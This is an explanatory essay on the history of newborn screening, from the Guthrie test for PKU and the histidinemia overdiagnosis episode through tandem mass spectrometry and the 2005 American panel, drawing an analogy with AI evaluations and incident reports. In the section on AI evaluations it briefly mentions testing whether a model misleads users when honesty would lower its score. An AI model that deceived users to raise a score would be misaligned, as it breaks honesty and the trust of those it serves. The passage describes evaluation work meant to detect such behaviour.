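# Adding tests because they became cheap: newborn screening by tandem mass spectrometry and the widening of AI evaluations and incident reports

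## One test for one disease: newborn screening from the 1960s to the 1980s

Newborn screening tests almost every baby, in the first days of life, for rare diseases that cause harm before symptoms appear. A nurse or midwife pricks the baby's heel, collects a few drops of blood on a filter-paper card, and sends the dried card to a laboratory. The laboratory runs a screening test, which is given to everyone in a group without symptoms to find those who need a confirming test. The conditions a programme tests for are its screening panel. The first programmes, in the United States in the early 1960s, had a panel of one disease. In the 1990s a single instrument, the tandem mass spectrometer, let laboratories look for dozens more at almost no extra cost, and panels grew faster than the evidence that early treatment helped.

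People who build and regulate artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can write a new test for an AI model in days and collect millions of alerts, but they often have no tested way to act on a positive result. How much they can learn from the medical history depends on its details, beginning with the disease that started newborn screening.

### Phenylketonuria and its diet

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot convert surplus phenylalanine, one of the amino acids that make up protein, into another amino acid, tyrosine. Phenylalanine builds up in the baby's blood from soon after birth, and either it or something the body makes from it poisons the developing brain. Without treatment, the usual result is profound intellectual disability.

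The Norwegian physician Asbjørn Følling identified phenylketonuria (PKU) in 1934, in two siblings whose mother had kept looking for an explanation. For years there was no treatment. Lionel Penrose, the leading British authority, held that one gene caused the abnormal chemistry and the disability independently, so correcting the chemistry would not help. Louis Woolf, a chemist at the children's hospital in Great Ormond Street, London, thought the chemistry caused the disability and proposed a diet to lower phenylalanine. Woolf and Adams (2020) recall in *The Early History of PKU* that colleagues told Woolf to get on with devising diagnostic tests.

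To make the diet, manufacturers broke milk protein down into amino acids and filtered them through charcoal to remove the phenylalanine. Dieticians then added back the other nutrients a child needs, along with a measured amount of milk, because infants need some phenylalanine to grow. Horst Bickel, a physician in Birmingham, tried the diet on a badly affected child, who improved dramatically. *Newborn Screening for Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases* notes in its account of the 1953 report that the child's development slipped back when the diet stopped. This reversal was strong evidence against Penrose's view.

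The diet only partly reversed the damage in patients treated in the 1950s, because doctors found them by testing the urine of children who were already disabled, at ages from one to twelve. In about 1958, nurses at Great Ormond Street noticed that one girl's father was visiting without her mother, who had just given birth elsewhere. Woolf's team tested the new baby at 17 days, found PKU and began the diet. She grew up with normal intelligence, though somewhat below that of an unaffected sibling. Because the diet prevents damage better than it reverses it, it works best on babies who still look well, so someone had to find them before symptoms appeared.

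### The Guthrie test

Robert Guthrie was a microbiologist in Buffalo, New York, with a son who had an intellectual disability and a niece whose PKU was recognised too late. Levy (2021), in *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening*, describes how Guthrie adapted a bacterial test from cancer research, first to monitor patients on the diet and then to find new patients. A technician punches a small disc from the blood-soaked paper and lays it on a gel that contains bacterial spores and a chemical that keeps them from growing. Phenylalanine seeps out of the disc and cancels the chemical's effect, so a ring of bacteria grows around the disc. A wider ring means more phenylalanine in the blood. Antibiotics in the baby or the mother can spoil the result, according to *Development of analytics in newborn screening*, and clinicians reported missed cases.

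Guthrie first tried the method at a school for people with learning disabilities, where it identified all 17 residents with known PKU and two more who were undiagnosed. Two hospitals in Jamestown, New York, sent the first newborn samples in 1961. The federal Children's Bureau then paid for a national trial. *Newborn Screening for Hemoglobinopathies and Thalassemias* gives the trial's goal as 400,000 newborns in 29 states. By the autumn of 1962, Massachusetts was testing all its babies.

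PKU screening spread partly through luck. Experts had put the frequency of PKU at about 1 in 25,000, which New York's regional laboratories considered too rare to justify testing everyone. Robert MacCready, who ran the Massachusetts laboratory, soon reported in letters that it had found nine cases among 53,000 babies, or about 1 in 6,000, and Levy credits those letters with winning over other states. The laboratory then tested almost 100,000 more babies before it found a tenth case, which brought the overall rate to roughly 1 in 15,000. *Hyperphenylalaninaemia of various types among three-quarters of a million neonates* (Walker, Clayton and colleagues, 1981) reports the same rate of persistently raised phenylalanine among 795,382 births in north London. MacCready later told Levy that newborn screening might never have happened if the long run without a case had come first.

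Many physicians objected to routine screening. Medical societies called it socialised medicine, and in 1964 the American Medical Association's governing body voted against compulsory testing. Consultants to the State of California wanted to know more about PKU before anyone screened for it. But by 1965 most American newborns were getting the test.

### What a positive result is worth

A 1962 paper suggested that Guthrie's method overestimated phenylalanine and would produce a great many false positives, which are positive results in infants who don't have the disease. Guthrie and Susi responded in 1963 in *A Simple Phenylalanine Method for Detecting Phenylketonuria in Large Populations*. They reported results from 682 infants, none of whom reached 4 milligrams per 100 millilitres, and predicted very few false positives. The number a programme can expect depends on three quantities.

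Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition. From these follows the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

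Among a million newborns, about 67 will have a condition that affects 1 baby in 15,000. A test with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9% will flag 66 of them. It will also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the 999,933 babies without the condition, which makes about 1,000 false positives. Of the 1,066 positive results, 66 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 6%.

Most people find this predictive value surprisingly low for so accurate a test. It is low because the disease is rare, so even a tiny error rate among the many healthy babies produces far more false positives than true ones. Perfect sensitivity would barely change the predictive value, whereas raising specificity to 99.99% would cut the false positives to about 100 and raise the predictive value to 40%. A much less accurate test can have a higher predictive value when the condition is common. Wilson and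 Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, give an example of 100 women, 20 of them anaemic, in which a blood test finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 80. Its specificity is only 88%, yet about two-thirds of its positive results are correct.

The same example shows that reducing one error rate can increase the other. If the laboratory lowers the haemoglobin level at which it calls a woman anaemic, false positives fall from 10 to 2, but the test finds only 15 of the 20 cases. Wilson and Jungner would generally accept a fairly high rate of false positives in order to miss very few cases. That is sensible as long as someone identifies the false positives before treatment starts.

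### The programme around the test

Separating true from false positives matters a great deal for PKU because the diet can do harm. Woolf and Adams admit that their team first aimed for a normal level of phenylalanine, and that infants deteriorated when the level sometimes fell too low. They settled on a target of one and a half to four times normal. A healthy baby put on the diet after an unchecked false positive would run a similar risk with no benefit.

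Confirmatory tests also have to distinguish conditions that look alike on a blood spot. In the first years of screening, doctors noticed that some babies with raised phenylalanine tolerated ordinary food quite well. These babies had a mild variant that needs no special diet. Other babies had high readings that returned to normal within days, because the phenylalanine had come from a mother with PKU.

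Those mothers show that a programme's responsibilities can last into a patient's adulthood. *A Life in Newborn Screening* (2016), a memoir by Harvey Levy, who joined the Massachusetts programme in the late 1960s, recounts how researchers learned that high phenylalanine in a pregnant woman with PKU can damage the fetus. Children of untreated pregnancies were at risk of small heads, heart defects and intellectual disability. A girl diagnosed through screening needs special food, regular blood tests and someone to adjust her diet to the results as she grows up, and she needs her doctors' help again when she wants children.

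Besides the test, a screening programme needs confirmation, treatment, long-term care, and evaluation of whether the children end up better off than they would have been without screening. In the 1960s these parts were often poorly connected. Levy remembers Massachusetts as the only state with physicians inside its screening laboratory. In many other states, according to the memoir, laboratory technicians with no training in the diseases helped decide which ones to add. This is one participant's recollection, and Levy, a physician, had a stake in the matter. But it describes a system in which the people who could most easily add a test were unlikely to know what would follow from it.

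Wilson and Jungner's book, which the World Health Organization commissioned, set out ten principles for deciding when to screen. They were thinking mainly of chronic diseases in adults and left infant screening aside as already well established, though they cited PKU as a disease worth looking for despite its rarity. Public health officials have used the list ever since. The right-hand column sorts the principles by subject, which the book did not do.

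| Principle, in brief | Concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The disease is a serious problem for those who have it or for the community | Disease |
| 2. Doctors have an accepted treatment | **Response** |
| 3. Services for diagnosis and treatment are within reach | **Response** |
| 4. The disease has a stage at which doctors can recognise it early | Disease |
| 5. A suitable test exists | Test |
| 6. People are willing to take the test | Test |
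| 7. Doctors understand the disease's natural history | Disease |
| 8. Those in charge agree on whom to treat | **Response** |
| 9. The cost, with diagnosis and treatment included, is reasonable beside other medical spending | Test and **response** |
| 10. The search for cases goes on continuously | Programme |

Only two of the ten principles are about the test alone. Wilson and Jungner call the ability to treat the condition "perhaps the most important" of all. For a disease that screening catches early, they want more than an available treatment. They want evidence that early treatment gives a better result than treatment at the usual time. Mass chest X-rays, for instance, found lung cancers before patients complained of symptoms, but in at least one survey those patients lived little longer than other lung cancer patients, if at all.

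The seventh principle supports the second, because nobody can say what a treatment has changed without knowing the condition's natural history, meaning what happens to people who have it if nobody treats them. Wilson and Jungner also warned that once doctors take early treatment for granted, they will think it unethical to withhold it, even for a trial, and people will accept its supposed benefit without proof. Wilson and Jungner urged researchers to run randomised trials, which assign patients to treatment or no treatment by chance, before that happened.

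PKU itself did not meet this standard. No trial randomised newborns to the diet or ordinary food. *Prospects for Cell-Directed Curative Therapy of Phenylketonuria (PKU)* describes the large American study that followed, which randomised babies to one of two target levels of phenylalanine. Even that comparison failed because families could not keep the levels within range. The natural course of PKU also varied more than doctors supposed. *Untreated PKU Patients without Intellectual Disability* describes 16 people who had very high phenylalanine and were diagnosed late but did not have intellectual disability.

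The case for the diet is nonetheless very strong, because the effect is so large. Untreated PKU usually causes profound disability, while people who start the diet early and keep to it typically have intelligence in the average range, according to *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria*. A handful of exceptions cannot explain so large a difference. The critics of the 1960s were right that the evidence was weak, but wrong to doubt that the diet helped children. The danger was that others would conclude they could always start screening first and gather the evidence later.

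### Histidinemia

The dried blood spot could be tested for much more than phenylalanine, and Guthrie soon had bacterial tests for several other disorders. One was histidinemia, which looked very much like PKU. People with histidinemia lack a working enzyme for breaking down the amino acid histidine, so it rises in their blood to several times the normal level. The condition turned out to be about as common as PKU, at roughly 1 in 12,000 births. Levy (2002), in *Histidinemia*, reports that in the decade after its discovery, doctors described intellectual disability and speech difficulties in their patients so often that they took speech trouble to be a typical sign. *The nutritional therapy of histidinemia* (1979) describes a diet using a histidine-free amino acid mixture, which kept blood histidine under control, but leaves open whether patients needed it.

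A regional screening programme in north-west England was finding cases of histidinemia from 1966. New York State added a test for it in 1975, according to the Wadsworth Center's chronology of its laboratory, and Japan included it when national screening began there in 1977.

By then there was already good reason for doubt. Massachusetts had been finding babies with histidinemia through urine tests, and Levy and colleagues had left them untreated and followed their development. In 1974 they published results for 20 such children and six affected siblings. All spoke normally, and their average IQ was 107, against 108 for their unaffected siblings, who make a good comparison because they share parents and a home. Twenty-six children are too few to rule out a rare harm, but a loss as large as untreated PKU causes would have been obvious.

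Earlier doctors wrongly blamed high histidine for children's problems because they had been testing children who were already in difficulty. In *Histidinaemia. Part II*, Rosenmann, Scriver and colleagues (1983) reviewed 42 articles from 1961 to 1977 and found that 79% of the patients who had first come to notice had a disability, a seizure disorder or a problem with speech, learning or behaviour. But the severity of these problems was unrelated to the amount of histidine in the blood, and the published cases with such problems made up only about 1% of everyone with the condition. The other 99% were well, and no one had any reason to test them.

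Later follow-ups had similar results. Coulombe, Kammerer and colleagues (1983), in *Histidinaemia. Part III*, gave IQ, reading and mathematics tests to 21 untreated children and teenagers from families that newborn screening had identified, and found normal development. Levy worked on both that study and the first, so findings from elsewhere are important. In Japan, according to *Biochemical diagnosis and mass screening for hereditary amino acid disorders*, almost all of more than 1,500 patients developed normally without a special diet. In north-west England, doctors put 47 infants on a low-histidine diet, for 21 months on average, before stopping the practice in 1981. Lam, Cleary and colleagues (1996), in *Histidinaemia*, found no benefit from the diet. Their treated and untreated children were born in different years, which weakens the comparison, although the team adjusted for the general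 rise in IQ scores over time.

Histidinemia is harmless for nearly everyone who has it, though some doubt remains about a small minority. Levy and the geneticist Charles Scriver suggested that high histidine might add to the risk for a baby who is also short of oxygen at birth, and that perhaps 1% of patients could benefit from treatment. Japan stopped screening for the condition in 1993 (Tajima, 2022, *Newborn Screening in Japan*), and by the early 2000s only Quebec still screened for it. In *Ethical and Psychosocial Implications of Genomic Newborn Screening*, Levy (2021) recalls that Guthrie was still arguing for adding histidinemia in the late 1980s or early 1990s, when the two shared a taxi to a New York airport. Levy replied that the test would frighten parents, label healthy children as sick and put some of them on a difficult and expensive diet.

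The babies really did have histidinemia, so these were not false positives, and a better laboratory method would only have found more of them. This problem is called overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. Outcome studies found it again once screening panels had grown. Positive predictive value does not measure overdiagnosis, because a programme can be right about every child it flags and still help none of them.

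### AI evaluations, incident reports and validated follow-up

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. One evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, and another whether it misleads users when telling the truth would lower its score. Like a heel prick, an evaluation can be done before any harm occurs, and a developer can run the same one on every new model. An AI incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. It comes from a user, journalist, company or regulator after the event, and is closer to a doctor's published case than to a screening test. Incident reports can mislead in the same way as the first histidinemia cases, because people seldom write up the times when nothing went wrong.

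In both fields, validated follow-up means an action taken after a positive result that has been shown to give better outcomes than waiting. The early diet for PKU qualifies, even without a perfect trial. The diet for histidinemia does not, because it lowered histidine but the children would have developed just as well without it. For an AI model, the action might be delaying release, training the model further, or adding a safeguard, which is a measure meant to reduce the harm a model could do, such as monitoring or restricted access. To validate the action, someone has to show that it leads to less harm than if the developer had changed nothing. A better score on the same evaluation doesn't show this, just as a lower histidine level didn't show that the diet helped the children.

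## Dozens of results from one blood spot: tandem mass spectrometry, 1990 to 2004

For its first thirty years, newborn screening needed a separate test for almost every disease. A laboratory that wanted to add histidinemia to its PKU test had to prepare more gels and punch more discs, so it had a practical reason to ask whether the disease was worth finding. Tandem mass spectrometry (MS/MS) removed most of that reason. It identifies and measures many molecules in one sample by weighing them, breaking them and weighing the pieces. *Use of tandem mass spectrometry for multianalyte screening of dried blood specimens* (2003) describes laboratories rapidly replacing their one-disease tests with a single analysis for many diseases, to which they could easily add more. This kind of analysis is called a multiplex test.

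Chemists first tried MS/MS on newborns' blood spots in about 1990, running five to ten samples a day. Maher, in *News Notes*, puts the number of American babies tested at 60,000 in 1996 and about 500,000 in 2000, or roughly one birth in eight. Hannon, Grosse and colleagues, in *Using Tandem Mass Spectrometry for Metabolic Disease Screening Among Newborns*, a 2001 work group report published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), write that much of the early demand came from outside the state programmes. Only Massachusetts, North Carolina and Wisconsin routinely ran the part of the test that finds diseases new to screening. But a company in Pennsylvania, Neo Gen Screening, and an institute in Dallas sold the test to parents and hospitals, and parents' groups campaigned for it. In February 2001 the magazine *Good Housekeeping* published an article titled "$25 for your baby's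 life".

### From a blood spot to a concentration

As in the Guthrie test, a technician starts by punching a small disc from the dried blood spot. The technician drops the disc into one of the 96 wells on a plastic plate, where methanol draws out amino acids, including phenylalanine, and acylcarnitines. Acylcarnitines are fatty acids or other organic acids attached to carnitine, a small molecule that helps move them around the cell.

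The methanol also contains internal standards. These are known amounts of the molecules the laboratory wants to measure, made slightly heavier by replacing a few hydrogen atoms with deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. In the 1990s method, the technician then treats the extract with butanol, which converts the molecules into butyl esters, which the instrument detects more easily.

Next the molecules need an electric charge, because the instrument steers them with electric fields. In the usual method, electrospray, a needle at high voltage sprays the liquid into a mist. The droplets evaporate and leave charged molecules, or ions, which fly into the first mass filter. This filter is usually four parallel rods with a changing voltage, and each setting lets through only ions with a particular ratio of mass to charge. Since nearly all of these ions carry a single charge, the filter in effect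 sorts them by weight.

Different molecules can weigh the same, so weight alone does not reliably identify them. The selected ions pass into a collision cell, where they hit atoms of a gas such as argon and break up. A second mass filter weighs the fragments and a detector counts them. Two molecules of equal weight seldom break into the same pieces, so the weights of the ion and its fragment together identify a molecule much more reliably than either alone. The run takes about two minutes and measures about 20 molecules.

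The detector's count is not yet a concentration. Some of each molecule stays behind in the paper, and some never picks up a charge. The heavy standard behaves almost identically in the well and the spray, so it suffers nearly the same losses, and the filters can still tell the two apart by weight. The laboratory therefore works from the ratio of the two signals:

concentration in the blood = concentration that the standard represents × (signal from the baby's molecule ÷ signal from the standard)

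Hannon and colleagues noted that raw counts can differ between instruments, but wanted concentrations calculated from these ratios to agree within 10%.

### Octanoylcarnitine and MCAD deficiency

The strongest argument for MS/MS was a disease that the Guthrie test could not detect. A child who has not eaten for some hours burns fat, which cells do by shortening fatty acids two carbon atoms at a time. Children with medium-chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase (MCAD) deficiency lack a working enzyme for the middle of this process, so fatty acids with eight carbons build up, and many attach to carnitine, forming octanoylcarnitine. The child seems healthy until an infection or a missed feed forces the body to rely on fat. Blood sugar then falls, and the child can slip into a coma and die. Doctors have sometimes attributed such deaths to sudden infant death syndrome, according to *Medium Chain Acyl CoA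 Dehydrogenase*, an information sheet from West Virginia's health department.

As a butyl ester, octanoylcarnitine has a mass of 344 units, and a standard with three deuterium atoms has a mass of 347. Both produce a fragment of mass 85 when they break. The laboratory sets the first filter to 344 and the second to 85 and counts the ions, then moves the first filter to 347 and counts again. If the standard represents 0.2 micromoles per litre of blood and the baby's signal is five times as strong, the baby's blood contains 1 micromole per litre. The laboratory compares this with its cutoff, the level above which it calls a result abnormal.

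A high reading is only a screening result. Octanoylcarnitine also rises in a rarer and more severe disorder, multiple acyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency, so the laboratory checks the other acylcarnitines too. The ratio of octanoylcarnitine to its ten-carbon counterpart helps separate true from false positives. Doctors then confirm the diagnosis with other methods, such as testing the urine for organic acids or the DNA for common mutations. Repeating the blood-spot test can mislead, because acylcarnitine levels fall as a baby gets older.

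The family cannot safely wait for all this, so Hannon and colleagues advised doctors to give parents feeding instructions as soon as the first abnormal result arrived. For MCAD deficiency, the advice is to feed the baby regularly and get help if it stops eating. Unlike the PKU diet, this costs little and is almost harmless to a healthy baby.

As of 2001, early estimates of the danger from MCAD deficiency varied widely. Hannon and colleagues cited death rates of 20% to 25% in the first three years of life, while *Tandem mass spectrometry in newborn screening*, a 2000 statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and the American Society of Human Genetics, put the risk of dying in the first episode at 30% to 50%. Both figures came from children diagnosed because they or a relative had fallen ill, and histidinemia had come to look dangerous in the same way. Screening of some 8.2 million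 newborns has since found MCAD deficiency in about 1 in 14,600. *Newborn screening for medium-chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency* reports that this is two to three times the rate doctors had found from symptoms in the same populations. Some of the additional children would probably never have fallen ill, although later outcome studies support screening for the disease.

### Signals nobody asked for

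A laboratory can set the instrument to scan for a whole family of molecules or to measure only chosen ones. To scan for acylcarnitines, the operator fixes the second filter at 85, the mass of a fragment they share, and sweeps the first filter across a range of masses. Every molecule that breaks to give that fragment shows up as a peak. Amino acids lose an uncharged piece with a mass of 102, so the operator sweeps both filters together, 102 units apart. Either scan detects the whole family, including unrecognised molecules and markers of diseases that nobody has decided to screen for.

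The other way is to give the instrument a list of paired weights, such as 344 and 85. It counts ions for one pair, moves to the next, and records nothing for molecules that are not on the list. New England's regional laboratory measured its chosen markers this way in just under two minutes per sample. The American College of Medical Genetics pointed out that a laboratory that prefers to scan can get a similar result by setting its software to ignore certain ions. Programmes using MS/MS therefore did not have to report everything it could detect, and leaving a setting unchanged was also a choice.

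That choice had limits, because a marker often indicates more than one disease. One acylcarnitine rises in both propionic acidaemia and methylmalonic acidaemia, so a programme that looks for either will find both. A marker can also come from the mother. When laboratories looked for a deficiency of 3-methylcrotonyl-CoA carboxylase, an enzyme that helps break down the amino acid leucine, some of the abnormal blood spots came from healthy babies whose mothers had the deficiency. The mothers had no symptoms and had not asked for a test. *The Use of Whole Genome and Exome Sequencing for Newborn Screening* notes that MS/MS detected some disorders that meet Wilson and Jungner's principles and others that do not.

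### Fixed costs, marginal costs and the cost of care

The most detailed early costing, the British study *Clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of neonatal screening for inborn errors of metabolism* (Pandor, Eastham and colleagues, 2004), put the price of a complete system at about £175,000, or about £31,000 a year over a seven-year working life at a 6% discount rate. The instrument also needs a full-time laboratory officer, a fifth of a clinical scientist's time, maintenance and a supply of internal standards. A laboratory pays nearly all of this whether it tests many babies or few, so the cost per baby depends mostly on how many samples it runs.

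| Samples a year on one instrument | Laboratory cost per sample |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | £3.96 |
| 40,000 | £2.00 |
| 60,000 | £1.35 |
| 80,000 | £1.03 |

These figures fit a fixed cost of about £79,000 a year plus 4 pence a sample for reagents. The older PKU tests cost an average of 92 pence, less than MS/MS at any of these volumes. Switching for PKU alone would have cost an extra £54,900 per 100,000 babies without improving their health. Laboratories therefore had a strong incentive to expand their panels, because an instrument bought for newborn screening was hard to justify if it detected only PKU.

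Once a laboratory had the instrument, adding another condition cost very little. The American College of Medical Genetics estimated that MS/MS would add about $10 per sample to an existing programme, however many conditions the programme chose. For MCAD deficiency, Pandor and colleagues added 10 pence per sample for materials and £3,500 a year for a scientist's time. Their largest addition was 30 pence per baby for the midwife to explain the new test and get the parents' consent. For two further conditions, glutaric aciduria type I and homocystinuria, they added only the 10 pence per sample.

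Those pennies cover only the screening. Testing one blood spot for several diseases does not reduce the cost of confirming or treating each case. Confirming a suspected case of glutaric aciduria cost £130, and homocystinuria £160. An hour of a consultant's time after diagnosis cost another £64. Treatment can last a lifetime. The American College of Medical Genetics expected the new conditions to raise the number of patients that screening identified each year by 50% to 100%. The additional patients would require more doctors, nutritionists and genetic counsellors, as well as special foods that many American insurers did not cover.

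Early treatment can also save money, and for MCAD deficiency the expected savings outweighed the added cost of screening. Pandor, Eastham and colleagues (2006), in *Economics of tandem mass spectrometry screening of neonatal inherited disorders*, estimated that using MS/MS to screen for both PKU and MCAD deficiency would save £17,298 per 100,000 babies, compared with the older PKU tests, and add about 57 years of life. They assumed that 8.3 babies in 100,000 have MCAD deficiency, 30% of these never fall ill, and one in eight of the others becomes disabled without screening, at an average lifetime cost of £188,500. Without screening, then, about 0.7 children per 100,000 births would become disabled, at a lifetime cost of about £137,000. Saving that amount would more than pay for the instrument.

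So the estimated saving depends on preventing less than one disability per 100,000 births. It is uncertain, and the model's estimates ranged from a saving of £129,174 to a net cost of £66,434. The addition still looked worthwhile, because it would have gained those 57 years of life even at a small net cost. For most of the other conditions, nobody could confidently make a comparable calculation. The laboratory cost was small and well known, but there was little evidence of how many deaths and disabilities early treatment would prevent.

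### How false positives add up

A single MS/MS test has high specificity. *Newborn screening using tandem mass spectrometry*, a systematic review of six studies, found false positive rates below 0.046% for PKU and below 0.023% for MCAD deficiency. In Britain the MCAD figure would mean about three false positives for every true case, which is very few for such a rare disease.

MS/MS also improved screening for PKU itself, because it measures phenylalanine and tyrosine together. A baby with PKU cannot convert phenylalanine into tyrosine, so the ratio between them is more informative than phenylalanine alone. When researchers retested stored blood spots from California, using the ratio removed 90 of 91 false positives and missed no baby with PKU, according to the Medical Advisory Secretariat's *Neonatal Screening of Inborn Errors of Metabolism Using Tandem Mass Spectrometry* (2003), an assessment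 for Ontario's health ministry.

A long panel can cancel out this progress. If a test wrongly flags a share *f* of healthy babies for each of *n* conditions, and the errors are independent of one another, the share of healthy babies with at least one false positive is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a laboratory screens for 30 conditions, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000, a healthy baby has a 99.95% chance of passing the screen for any one condition but only a 98.5% chance of passing all 30. Roughly 1,490 in every 100,000 healthy babies would be flagged, compared with 50 for a single condition. To hold the total at 50, the laboratory would have to cut the false positive rate for each condition to about 1 in 60,000.

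Hannon and colleagues reported that a full MS/MS panel finds a disorder in 1 baby in 4,000 to 5,000, or about 22 in 100,000. Screening 100,000 babies would also produce 1,490 false positives, so the positive predictive value would be about 1.5%, even though every test on the panel has a specificity of 99.95%. Investigating those false positives at £130 each would cost about £194,000, more than the roughly £145,000 it would cost to run all 100,000 samples through the instrument.

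False positive rates varied widely among early programmes. The Medical Advisory Secretariat cited a rate of more than 1.9% in North Carolina, and 1.28% in a Taiwanese pilot study that screened 2,100 babies for 15 disorders. The Taiwanese study therefore had about 27 false positives and two real cases. New England screened more than 160,000 babies for 23 disorders and flagged only about 0.3% of them. It found 42 affected babies, so about 8% of its positive results were correct.

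About half of New England's flagged babies came from the 5% who needed intensive care or weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. False positives are therefore not spread evenly, although the formula assumes they are. A sick or premature baby may have several abnormal markers at once, so fewer babies are flagged than the formula predicts, though the number of false results is the same. A programme can also avoid many false positives by setting separate rules for these babies. Careful work on cutoffs and ratios can offset much of the effect of a longer panel, but each added condition requires more of that work.

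### What the early assessments concluded

Britain examined the question first. In 1997 the National Health Service published two reviews, which Pandor and colleagues later updated. Rodney Pollitt and colleagues saw a strong case for MS/MS, but only for clearly defined diseases, and proposed a three-year pilot study. Carol Seymour and colleagues thought the evidence too weak for general use and recommended five years of research on PKU, MCAD deficiency and glutaric aciduria type I. Nobody funded either study. When the health service returned to the question, other countries were already adopting the technology. The service's advisers felt they could not wait for new research, so they commissioned another review of the existing literature.

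A randomised trial would have been very hard to run. The Medical Advisory Secretariat's assessment includes an estimate that a British trial would need more than 3 million babies, about five years of births, to show that screening halved death and disability from MCAD deficiency by the age of two. So many would be needed because only about 250 of them would have the condition. Many doctors also thought it wrong to leave affected babies in a comparison group untreated, a difficulty Wilson and Jungner had foreseen. Two British specialists, James Leonard and Carol Dezateux, complained that screening again looked to be "driven by enthusiasm and opinion rather than by evidence".

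Pandor and colleagues favoured using MS/MS to screen for PKU and MCAD deficiency together, but opposed adding other conditions for the time being. They wrote that the low cost of extending the panel did not justify including everything the instrument could detect. For many of the other disorders, they found no firm figures on frequency, natural history or the benefit of early treatment. A British pilot study of MCAD screening began in March 2004.

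The CDC work group took no position on which conditions to include. Its report grew out of a workshop in San Antonio in June 2000, and its members included a scientist from Neo Gen Screening. That company and Micromass, which made the instruments, were among the workshop's partners. The group favoured the technology and urged states to consider it, but acknowledged that some programmes were "expanding without scientific support". Hannon and colleagues wanted states to secure specialist care and special foods before they started screening. They also called for national data on outcomes, since no single state would find enough children with a rare disease to learn whether treatment worked. No adequate system existed for collecting such data.

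Ontario turned its judgement into a score. The Medical Advisory Secretariat gave each condition up to three points for each of four criteria, and higher totals favoured screening. These are its scores for five of the conditions that MS/MS can detect:

| Condition | Frequency | Treatment | Low added cost | Other places test for it | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
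| MCAD deficiency | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Glutaric aciduria type I | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 3 | 6–7 |
| Maple syrup urine disease | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Homocystinuria | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The secretariat concluded that PKU and MCAD deficiency were the most likely candidates, as the British had. But its last criterion, whether other programmes already tested for a condition, is a poor guide to benefit. Maple syrup urine disease and homocystinuria each got half their points from it. If every government scored conditions this way, each new programme would strengthen the case for the next one without any new evidence about the children.

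The secretariat also gave a better argument for a longer panel. Some rare diseases were much more common in particular communities in Ontario, including Aboriginal communities and families from the Middle East. With older methods, the province might have had to find those families and test their babies separately. MS/MS could test every baby for almost the same price. But this argument justifies screening only if the babies identified can be helped.

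### Required and optional tests in Massachusetts

Massachusetts was among the first states to use MS/MS on all newborns, and it treated conditions differently depending on how strong the case for screening was. In 1999 it made screening for MCAD deficiency mandatory and offered tests for a longer list of metabolic disorders as an optional pilot programme. The state still divides its tests into required and optional ones, according to *Current Status of Newborn Bloodspot Screening Worldwide 2024*. It requires tests for conditions with a known effective treatment, and parents can refuse these only on religious grounds. It also offers optional tests, at no extra charge, for conditions still under study.

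The arrangement suits a multiplex test well. The laboratory can use the same blood spot and instrument for both groups, so the state can screen for a condition without imposing the test on everyone. It can then learn how common the condition is and how often the test is wrong before making a final decision. The arrangement has continued with newer methods, such as a DNA test for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The programme has reported results of that test from 179,467 newborns.

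Researchers learn much less about treatment from a pilot of this kind, because doctors will usually treat the babies it finds, and there is no similar unscreened group to compare them with unless researchers follow children in another state. Making a test optional also does little to limit how many babies get it. When Bavaria asked parents for written consent to its expanded programme, only about 1% refused.

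## The American panel of 2005 and the dispute over its evidence

Massachusetts could divide its tests into required and optional ones because each American state chooses its own screening panel. In the early 2000s some states required tests for only three conditions and others for as many as 43, so whether a baby's MCAD deficiency was found could depend on the state of birth. A national task force called for a standard list in 2000. The Health Resources and Services Administration (2005), a federal agency that supports care for mothers and children, asked the American College of Medical Genetics to develop one. It expected the college to rely on the best scientific evidence, and also asked for a decision matrix that states could use when considering further additions.

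The college's working group considered 84 conditions and published its conclusions in 2005. It named 29 core conditions that every state should screen for and 25 secondary conditions that did not meet the core standard but that laboratories should still report. It left out the other 30. MS/MS could detect 20 of the core conditions. A year earlier, Pandor and colleagues had reviewed much the same evidence for Britain and supported MS/MS screening only for PKU and MCAD deficiency.

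### How the college scored a condition

The college first surveyed the opinions of disease specialists, screening staff and advocates, and 292 people returned 3,949 assessments of individual conditions. *The Changing Moral Focus of Newborn Screening* (2008), a critical study by the President's Council on Bioethics, explains how the college converted these answers into scores out of 2,100, with up to 700 points each for the condition, the test and the treatment.

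| Part | Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Early treatment benefits the child | 200 |
| Condition | Early diagnosis benefits the family and society | 100 |
| Condition | Early treatment prevents death | 100 |
| Condition | The disease is common, severe if untreated, and hidden in the first two days | 300 |
| Test | The same run tests for many conditions | 200 |
| Test | The same markers reveal other conditions | 50 |
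| Test | Accuracy, cost, speed and other practical qualities | 450 |
| Treatment | Availability, cost, efficacy and simplicity of treatment, and access to diagnosis | 700 |

A multiplex test was worth as many points as benefit to the child. Grosse, Boyle and colleagues, all federal scientists, pointed out that benefits to the family carried as much weight as preventing the child's death. Effective treatment earned more points in the last part of the score, so the child's benefit counted for more than the first line of the table suggests. But a condition could still score highly without any benefit to the child. A common, devastating disease with no signs at birth, a perfect multiplex test and no treatment would get 700 points for the test and 300 for its frequency, severity and lack of signs at birth, a total of 1,000 before any points for the benefits of finding it. Most real candidates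 were rare and lost points for it.

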